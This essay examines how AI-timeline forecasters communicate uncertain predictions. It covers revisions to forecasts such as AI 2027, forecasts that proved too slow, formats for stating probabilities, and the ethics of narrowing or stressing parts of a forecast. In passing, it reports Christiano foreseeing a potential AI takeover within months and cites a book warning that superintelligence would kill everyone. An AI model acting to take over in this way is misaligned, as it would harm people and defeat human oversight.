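A forecaster who holds a wide distribution should expect to revise it often, but she should not be able to predict the direction. If she can foresee that next year she will give a higher probability of AGI by 2036, she should give the higher figure now. Lifland's dates moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the evidence, though a run of surprising news would produce the same pattern. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two well-known benchmarks, and explained that he had been discounting forecasts of early dates because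 he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and a little more confidence in them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because they had found better methods than extrapolating time horizons.

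Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues had to explain why they had been wrong. METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the group's most aggressive.

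Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is double the fastest earlier pace. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. By 10 November everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

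"Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" is a much narrower claim than the post's forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and so the same odds that it doesn't. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the post calls for one. If companies or governments take that advice and AI hasn't reached that level by the end of 2027, the forecast will be as hard to check as Imperial College's forecast of 510,000 deaths, and critics will probably treat it the same way.

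Tadepalli's (2026) *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* had already simplified the forecast, quoting the 35–65% range correctly but then summing it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. His objection to the substance is serious. After writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he came to think that people were updating too quickly. METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. People who forecast later dates mostly accept that this could happen but doubt that it leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The report has no evidence on that second step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspected that computing power for experiments explained much of the speed-up.

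The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the change under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. If these warnings prove too early, the public will be able to hold several well-known forecasts against the field by the end of 2027, and the careful ones may lose credibility along with the rest. The words "may" and "as soon as" should help, if Teigen's finding about "can" carries over to news headlines. But *AI 2027* added a paragraph about uncertainty to its website, which suggests that such words give limited protection once a forecast has a year as its title.

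### Forecasts that were too slow

The forecasters whose dates were too late have made errors at least as large. Todd's scoring in October 2026 includes these:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
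| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

The researchers' median for the mathematics problem appears to have been about 28 years too late. Todd gave it only a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

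The people who made these forecasts seem to have faced few consequences. No White House official announced that the researchers' timelines had been effectively disproved. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines once meant no sign of human-level AI within 30 years, and that many people who defend long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, which moved the expected date some 40 years earlier. Neither change received nearly as much coverage as Kokotajlo did in January 2026 for pushing his forecast back by a few years.

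Part of the reason is that a forecast that is too early fails publicly and on a known date, so critics of a 2027 forecast can write their articles in advance. If the event happens before 2054, a forecast of 2054 fails that day, when people are busy talking about the event. The slow forecasts also often came from surveys and panels, so no particular person is embarrassed when the median is wrong. And someone who warns of an early date usually wants people to make sacrifices because of it, which gives them a reason to remember if the warning was wrong.

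Named sceptics could be held more accountable when events prove them wrong. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But one remark about one forecast is little to judge a career by, and nobody appears to have measured whether audiences lose trust in sceptics, or in forecasters who predicted early dates, when events prove them wrong. Mockery of early forecasters is easy to find, but Kokotajlo's forecasts were still attracting serious attention ten months after newspapers reported that he had backed away from his earlier one, so the lasting harm to him may be modest.

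A forecast that is too late mainly harms whoever relied on it. A ministry that planned around the researchers' 2054 date would have had 28 years less than it expected, and the researchers would not have to answer for it. This gives a cautious forecaster a reason to publish a later date than the one she believes, which distorts the forecast as much as narrowing it would.

A dated forecast can also earn its author credit when the date arrives. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story like the later *AI 2027*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed the story this December and found that its technical forecasts had held up. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, agents built on them, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. His forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly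 failed. Readers could see both the successes and the failures by judging each claim separately, which a forecast of a single year would not have allowed.

Nardo warns that forecasters built their reputations on technical questions, while politics and economics increasingly decide what happens with AI. The November forecast depends on a political or economic question, because its odds for 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

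## Ways of stating wide uncertainty that people can use

People remember a forecaster for the year she named, so a forecaster with a wide distribution needs another short way to state it. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, lists nine ways of expressing uncertainty about a quantity, from a full probability distribution down to a brief mention that uncertainty exists. The table gives Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast in the five forms most useful for AI dates. The forecast is for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

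| Form | The forecast |
|---|---|
| Best guess with bounds | As likely as not by 2030, with an 80% chance that it comes between 2027 and the early 2050s |
| Chance by a named year | 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033, 76% by January 2037 |
| Three percentiles | One chance in four by 2028, even odds by 2030, three in four by about the end of 2036 |
| Chart | A curve that peaks in 2028 and trails off past 2050 |
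| Word tied to a number | It will probably (63%) come before January 2033 |

### A best guess with bounds

Giving a range with a best estimate seems to do little to reduce trust in a speaker, but readers may still misjudge how the probability is spread between the bounds. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, asked people what distribution they imagined behind a numerical range. Answers varied widely, with some people picturing something like a bell curve and others thinking every value about equally likely. Seeing a best estimate made people more likely to picture a bell curve.

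An AI forecast is neither spread evenly over its range nor symmetrical around a best guess. Someone who hears only "an 80% chance between 2027 and the early 2050s" and spreads that 80% evenly will put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at about 23%, whereas Kokotajlo put it at 50% or more. "Best guess 2030" only partly corrects this, because the listener may picture a symmetrical curve that peaks in 2030. "As likely as not by 2030" is better because the listener learns how much of the probability comes early.

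Climate scientists kept a wide range in public use for decades. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a US committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it near 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) started from the same bounds in 1990 and has revised them since:

| Report | Bounds | Best estimate |
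|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

Van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998) that scientists had kept the same bounds while changing what they meant. By 2007 the panel was calling its interval "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, so there could be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it.

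The panel narrowed the interval in 2007 but reversed the change six years later, when newer studies pointed to lower values. It also dropped its best estimate, because its lines of evidence disagreed. Some commentators treated the reduced lower bound as good news. Matt Ridley's article in the Wall Street Journal had the headline "Dialing Back the Alarm on Climate Change". But Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argued in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty: When Is Good News Bad?* (2015) that reducing the lower bound while the upper bound stays the same also increases uncertainty, which can leave society worse off. The 2021 narrowing was easier to explain, since the new interval lay inside the old one and the best estimate was the same as in 1979.

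Governments signed the 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement while the climate interval was still wide, so its width didn't prevent them from agreeing. This doesn't show that they would accept a wide interval for AI. The top of the climate interval was three times the bottom, compared with about 33 times for Ord's, and every value in the climate interval implied warming. Climate science also had one official body to issue the interval and defend it.

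### A chance by a named year

Weather forecasters have the most experience giving the public probabilities. Joslyn and LeClerc tested how people use them in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company who had to decide whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and others also saw how uncertain it was. The second group salted more often when they should have and less often when they didn't need to, and they trusted the forecast more. People who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on the forecasts when they became less accurate, but the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect.

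Another group got advice on whether to salt, much like an official weather warning. The advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate produced the best decisions.

A probability helps because people can weigh it against the cost of a precaution. If salting costs a sixth as much as the penalty, a manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. On many such nights the most likely temperature is above freezing, so a manager who sees only that figure will leave the roads unsalted. An official who hears "2030" may similarly put off a cheap precaution that a 28% chance by January 2029 would justify. But Joslyn and LeClerc's participants made the same kind of decision repeatedly and saw the results, whereas an official will face the arrival of advanced AI only once.

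People can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what that phrase meant. Most New Yorkers chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A listener could similarly take "a 28% chance that AI matches top experts" to mean that AI will match them at 28% of tasks.

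Professional forecasters have made a related mistake. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked each expert on its panel to estimate what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the world. The institute then reported these estimated shares as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress, as quoted in the critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

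The two statements can differ widely. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 would answer 23%, even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, the institute has since reworded its report to say what the experts were estimating. A percentage needs a stated event and date, and a listener should be able to imagine how someone would check it.

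### Two or three percentiles

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers and recommended summarising it with two dates and their probabilities, not just the year with a 50% chance. His short version is that the researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will become feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103.

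His longer version also includes how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. A reader who sees only "20%" can't tell whether it reflects one expert's uncertainty or disagreement within the group.

For readers who need something even simpler, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This leaves out the probability and gives only a range of dates. A reader would probably conclude that full automation won't be feasible before 2048, although the median expert gives it a one in five chance of being feasible by then.

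The choice of what to summarise matters at least as much as the format. Grace had asked separately about tasks and occupations, and Adamczewski found that people had reported the answer about tasks far more widely, which gives earlier dates. He combined the two so that nobody could choose between them. The original analysis of the tasks question alone puts the 20% date at 2031, but a reader could also see "20% by 2048" reported for the same researchers.

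### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

A forecaster can fix the year and give a probability, as in "28% by January 2029", or fix the probability and give a year, as in "even odds by 2030". Both describe points on the same curve, so a forecaster with a settled distribution could answer either kind of question consistently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on Grace's first survey, calls the two forms logically equivalent apart from the points they sample. Yet the two forms produced different answers on every forecasting question in that survey.

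The difference was still there in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one form of the question in the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show the gap for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for a number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for a probability gave median answers of 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years.

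Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found an even-odds date of roughly 2040 in one group and 2057 in the other. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year drop since the previous survey, but the drop drew much more attention. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

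A survey about AI consciousness shows that the form of the question can also change the width of a forecast. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. The middle of the forecast did not depend on the form, but the two ends did:

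| Median chance that such a system exists | People asked for a probability | People asked for a year |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 24% | 10% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 94% |

People who had to name years gave a much narrower forecast, and the public's raw answers contradict each other. The median member of the half that named years said the chance would reach 90% by 2075, while the median member of the other half gave a 60% chance by 2100.

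One likely reason is that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot truthfully name a year by which AI has a 90% chance of having it. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable.

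Fixing the year seems the better choice for a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen, since her percentages needn't reach 100. It also suits listeners who already have a date in mind, such as the end of a doctorate or the next election. But the choice of years may influence the answer. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years, for example, could suggest to respondents that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait. A forecaster can guard against this by working out her curve both ways, once with fixed years and once with fixed probabilities, and revising it until the answers agree. Survey respondents who saw only one form of the question could not do this.

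### Can people use several numbers at once?

One reader of Ord's essay objected that distributions make sense to him but would be useless to most of his friends unless he had an hour to explain them and something to draw on. When he told people that the date could well be between 2030 and 2040, they seemed to find this vague and unhelpful.

Another reader suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. American universities report the range of the middle half of their students' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, and teenagers and their parents manage to use it. The first reader doubted that this example would carry over to forecasts, and thought that more than 90% of people would find three numbers more confusing than two. The discussion ended close to a compromise of giving only the 25th and 75th percentiles.

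Some research supports the objection. Peters and colleagues (2007) found in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* that people choosing between hospitals did better with less information, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. But those participants had to compare several hospitals on several measures, which is harder than taking in two dates. The road-salting participants were given a probability beside a temperature, and their decisions showed no sign that they had trouble using it.

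Listeners also rarely need the whole distribution. A student deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate mostly needs to know the chance that transformative AI comes before she finishes, which is about one in five on Ord's forecast. A forecaster who asks what the listener is deciding can often give a single probability rather than a date.

Ord has suggested telling people with no particular decision in mind that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Kokotajlo's March forecast in the same style would be "it could come as early as 2027, and it will probably come before 2037". This wording uses two dates and no percentages, and it is no longer than many sentences that name one year. But "could" and "probably" are vague, so the listener can't tell from them that the chance of arrival by January 2029 is 28% rather than 5%.

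### A chart

A chart can show a whole distribution at once, including the long right tail that two numbers leave out, but viewers have to know what its lines and bands stand for. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, found that some people who saw a temperature interval drawn as a graphic took its ends for the daytime high and nighttime low, and so read a statement of uncertainty as two confident forecasts. People made this mistake less often when they read the same interval as text.

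Bands on charts of AI timelines can also confuse readers. Grace and colleagues drew a band around their combined forecast, and it was thinner in 2023 than in 2022. They explained in the caption that it was thinner because a larger sample made them surer of the average answer, not because the surveyed researchers' predictions had converged. A reader who skipped the caption could easily conclude that the experts were agreeing more closely on a date. The bars in another of the paper's charts show the uncertainty that the surveyed researchers expressed.

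On a chart of the chance for each year, viewers look first at the peak, which for Kokotajlo comes two years before his median. A cumulative curve, which rises from 0% towards 100%, has no peak, and viewers can read off the chance of arrival by any year. It also levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. A forecaster who publishes such a curve should still print two or three of its values beside it, because people who repeat the forecast will need to put it into words.

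### A word tied to a number

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on the reasons. Words feel more natural, a figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has, and numbers make it easier to hold a speaker accountable for an error. But people assume others understand the words as they do, and others often don't.

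The IPCC tried to solve this by publishing a table that converts words into probabilities. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to put numbers on these terms in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when people had the table.

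A much larger test followed, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) told the panel in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that readers in every sample interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists meant, taking "very likely" to be less likely and "very unlikely" to be more likely.

Some participants saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers came closer to the official meaning and varied less, and speakers of different languages agreed more. For "very likely", the share of estimates inside the official range almost doubled, from 19% to 37%, but nearly two thirds were still outside it.

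Ho and colleagues tried changing the definitions instead. They set new boundaries based on how Americans ordinarily understood the four terms, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian readers. On one method, "very likely" covered 65% to 100%. Between 40% and 50% of estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about a quarter for the panel's. Part of that gain is automatic, because a range 35 points wide will include more answers than one 10 points wide. The wider range also makes the term less informative, since a 70% chance and a 99% chance would get the same label.

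Budescu recommended that the panel revise its boundaries and always print a numerical range beside the word. Authors who were sure enough could narrow the range, for example to "likely (65%–75%)". Some years later, Janzwood reported in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the panel had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

An AI forecaster who wanted to borrow an official vocabulary would have to choose between several. Ho and colleagues also printed the lists then in use at the US National Intelligence Council and at Britain's Defence Intelligence, which disagreed about every term. Kokotajlo's three probabilities would get these labels:

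| Forecast | IPCC | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% by January 2029 | unlikely | unlikely | realistic possibility |
| 63% by January 2033 | about as likely as not | likely | likely |
| 76% by January 2037 | likely | likely | very likely |

An American official could therefore read that AI is "unlikely" to match top experts before 2029, while a British one read that this was a "realistic possibility", from the same forecast. Printing "28%" beside either term would reduce the difference, but a reporter might still keep the term and drop the number. A forecaster who wants people to prepare for the early case would do better to say "more than a one in four chance" and leave out "unlikely".

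## Honesty and influence

A forecaster who says "more than a one in four chance" and leaves out the word "unlikely" has told the truth, but she has also chosen the wording most likely to make people prepare. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider was unusually frank about this kind of choice in 1989, and an opponent was still quoting part of what he said against him in 1996.

### Schneider's double bind

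During the hot, dry summer of 1988, American reporters began to connect the heat, drought and fires with the greenhouse effect. Schneider (1988) wrote in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* that the attention pleased him, but he worried that if the next summer was cold and wet, which could easily happen, climate scientists might lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

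The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". The scientific method obliges scientists to mention their doubts, but they also want to prevent harm, which requires the public's attention. A twenty-second item on national television could reach 50 million Americans, but it left no time for caveats.

Schneider repeated the point to Discover magazine the following year. Scientists who wanted broad support needed media coverage, he said, so "we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about any doubts. He thought no formula could solve the problem, and each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest." He hoped that meant "being both."

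People who quote the passage against Schneider usually leave out its last sentence. The economist Julian Simon went further in March 1996, claiming in the American Physical Society's newspaper that Schneider had said scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue was printed. In his reply, Schneider printed the whole passage and explained that he had been complaining about sound bites, which leave no time to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

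Restoring the last sentence shows that Schneider wasn't recommending exaggeration, but it expresses a hope without saying how to fulfil it. His practical suggestions are more useful. He looked for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and compared the climate to dice on which greenhouse gases were replacing cold faces with warm ones. A single hot or cold year can't settle whether the dice are loaded, but waiting for enough throws to be sure is risky. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and nearly all probabilities in AI forecasts would need that label.

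He also suggested writing at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who had heard the short version could look up the caveats. *AI 2027* came with a longer version that included the caveats, but many reporters still took the date from the title.

### Four different acts

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. A reporter asks her when it is coming. She could answer in several ways, and a more confident colleague might use the same words.

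| Act | What the speaker says | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "It will be here by the end of 2028." | 30% by then |
| Stressing one true part | "There is a 30% chance that it comes by the end of 2028." | 30% by then |
| Sincere confidence | "It will be here by the end of 2028." | 95% by then |
| Declining to give numbers | "I don't give dates." | Could be anything |

Critics of AI forecasters often call all of these except the refusal overclaiming, but the objections to them differ. A forecaster who gives a narrower range than she believes misleads people about her own view, while a confident forecaster may well be wrong but reports what she thinks. A listener who hears only the answer can't tell them apart without asking how likely the speaker thinks a later date is.

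Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, offer principles for such choices: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and specifying the uncertainty of the conclusions. They consider some of these important in themselves and let scientists trade off the others, which are means to an end. Their example is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. The panel was unsure how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate, so the values it reported were incomplete, and some readers may have underestimated the danger.

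The sea-level case is a warning to cautious forecasters as well as bold ones. A scientist who leaves out whatever she can't quantify may feel scrupulous, but she can still give her audience a forecast that is too narrow and, in this case, too mild.

### Narrowing for the listener's own good

Few people openly defend saying something more precise than they believe. The philosopher Stephen John comes closest. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Carrie Figdor, a philosopher who disagrees with him, explains his reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023). On her account, John thinks the public holds naive beliefs about how science works. People may take an admission of uncertainty for incompetence, and policymakers may use it as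 a reason to do nothing. An institution that gave a spuriously precise climate estimate could therefore "well-lead" its audience, leaving people with truer beliefs. John accepts honesty as the default but would let institutions depart from it.

Experts behave this way fairly often. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who hears many views about trade agreements in academic seminars and few of them in public. Rodrik's colleagues believe "you should never provide ammunition to the barbarians", meaning people who don't understand the gains from trade. Moore also cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer.

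Moore objects that well-leading has to be secret. A forecaster can't announce that she is rounding 30% up to certainty to get people's attention, because the announcement would undo the effect. The method also depends on the audience already trusting the expert. Suspicious people look for what the expert left out, and they will trust her less if they find it.

Figdor adds that people choose which institutions to believe from among many competitors, so openness matters most to an institution that can't take the public's deference for granted. AI forecasters are in that position, since a few researchers with a website have much less standing to lose than the IPCC and many more rivals ready to point out anything they hide.

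John himself seems to rule out narrowing a date. In a companion paper, *Scientific deceit* (2018), he condemns "wishful speaking", which means asserting something that falls short of the scientific community's standards of evidence because of the benefits of people believing it. He imagines an epidemiologist who lacks the evidence to call a vaccine safe but calls it safe anyway, because even an unsafe vaccine would do more good than harm. He treats her statement as deceitful despite its good consequences.

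A forecaster who says "2028" to get ministers moving is doing much the same. The most natural way to reconcile John's two positions is that well-leading needs a well-established belief to lead people towards. Climate scientists have one in the fact that human emissions are warming the planet, but AI forecasters have no well-established date. The nearest they have is the conclusion that AI may arrive soon enough to justify preparing now, which a forecaster can say without inventing a precise date.

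### Fauci and herd immunity

The best-documented recent case of an expert adjusting a figure to suit his audience comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. A population reaches herd immunity when enough people are immune that an epidemic fades out. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R. Early data from China and Italy suggested that R was about 3, which gives a share of about two thirds, and most experts said "60 to 70 percent".

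Anthony Fauci, who advised both the Trump administration and the incoming Biden one, at first gave the same figure. In late 2020 he began saying "70, 75 percent", and in a television interview that December he went up to 85. The next day, 17 December according to Planetizen, he told Donald McNeil of the New York Times that he had been raising the number on purpose. According to McNeil's story, which also ran in the Deccan Herald as *How much herd immunity is enough*, he did so partly because of new science and partly because of polls. He said 70 to 75% when only about half of Americans said they would take a vaccine, and when newer polls put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He believed the real range was between 70% and 90%, but he wouldn't say 90% in public because it might discourage people.

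Fauci has a better defence than most people who shade a number. The evidence increasingly pointed to a higher herd immunity threshold. Superspreader events and a more transmissible virus could push R to 5, which gives a threshold of 80%, and prominent epidemiologists told McNeil that the original 60 to 70% was almost certainly too low. Fauci's figure of 70 to 75% was at the lower end of the range he believed. He also had a practical purpose, since a country that gave up on vaccination would not reach the threshold, whatever it was.

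But Fauci's figure reflected both the virus and opinion polls, and people who used it didn't know how much each had contributed. After the interview, listeners had reason to wonder whether polls would shape his next revision too. The philosopher Hugh Desmond, writing about pandemic experts, describes a general trade-off in which playing down uncertainty can spur people to act but harms the expert if the statement proves wrong. Fauci's case suggests that the expert can be harmed even if the statement is roughly right, when the public learns how he chose it.

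Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunization, answered the same question differently. She told McNeil that 60 to 70% now seemed too low, but she declined to give a new figure. "We should say we just don't know," she said, adding that the answer would depend on the community. Her answer gave people the direction of the change and a reason, but no number to plan with. If Fauci had given his own range of 70 to 90%, he would have been as honest as O'Brien and more informative.

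### Which true part to stress

In an essay for Forethought, Ord describes how two people with the same probability distribution can give opposite impressions of it. One says that AI could transform the world within just a few years, while the other says that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own forecast. He thinks much of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution.

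There is good reason to stress the early part of a forecast. An event that has a decent chance of coming soon, and would be enormously important if it did, deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests, because there would be little time to prepare. A doctor who mentions a 10% chance of cancer before an 80% chance of something harmless is not deceiving the patient, but she would be if she mentioned only the cancer and let him think it was the likely diagnosis. Similarly, saying "it could be here by 2028" is deceptive if the speaker knows that listeners will hear "it will".

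The title of *AI 2027* is the hardest case because it has no room for a probability. Yudkowsky wrote in an online discussion that he had shaken his head at it for "sacrificing credibility come 2027" in exchange for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained before launch.

Kokotajlo also described how the group chose the title. In an internal survey, his favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", a reference to his 2021 story about 2026. He ranked "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Earlier discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. Looking back, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the title they used, and even that proposal included a web address containing the year.

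Others in the discussion defended the title:

- **It got the scenario read.** One participant thought the alternatives would have drawn less attention, and that the scenario would do good even if AI arrived later, provided readers understood the dangers and found the events believable. The scenario certainly had readers. Vice President J.D. Vance was one of them, and an interviewer soon afterwards got him to discuss whether the United States could pause AI development. But nobody can say how many people a plainer title would have attracted.
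- **The exact year will hardly matter.** Another participant argued that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against its authors, and that if it isn't, "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved them.
- **People with early dates should say so.** Oliver Habryka, who thought he had some influence on the project, argued that anyone who believes AI will arrive that soon should say it loudly, so that others treat it as urgent and she can stand corrected if it doesn't happen.

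Habryka makes a good argument for publishing a median, but it supports the title "AI 2027" less well, because no author's median was 2027 when the scenario came out. The claim that the exact year will hardly matter also seems too generous. A story called "AI 2029" would have been closer to what most of its authors believed, and would have given them two more years before anyone could mock them.

The title *AI 2027* falls between stressing and narrowing. 2027 was the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast, and readers who reached the footnotes weren't misled, but most people who have heard of the paper probably know little more than its name.

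### Meaning every word

Some people who sound very certain about AI risk are as certain as they sound. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote of their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We do not mean that as hyperbole" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). They are confident about what superintelligence would do but much less committed about when it will come. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander, whose own probability of disaster is below 25%, guesses that theirs is around 95–99%, though he finds them cagey about it.

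Soares thinks people who share his worries should state those worries at full strength. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which the most anyone else dared to say was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it could start in as little as three years. Soares doesn't believe there is a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness, because people can tell when a speaker is hiding something. He says critics often accuse him of trying to escape that trade-off.

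As evidence, he reports that before publication he and Yudkowsky sent the book to about seven national security professionals, hoping for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But he also reports that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't do so in public. These responses are decent evidence that blunt language doesn't repel serious readers, but weak evidence that it changes what officials do.

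The governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write it concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary business regulation because nobody had told them what it was for. Both explanations fit the facts, as Soares admits. Alexander observes that cautious and blunt people both hold their views honestly, and that each group, "coincidentally", thinks its own message is better public relations. Forecasters should therefore be a little suspicious when their natural way of talking also seems to them the most persuasive.

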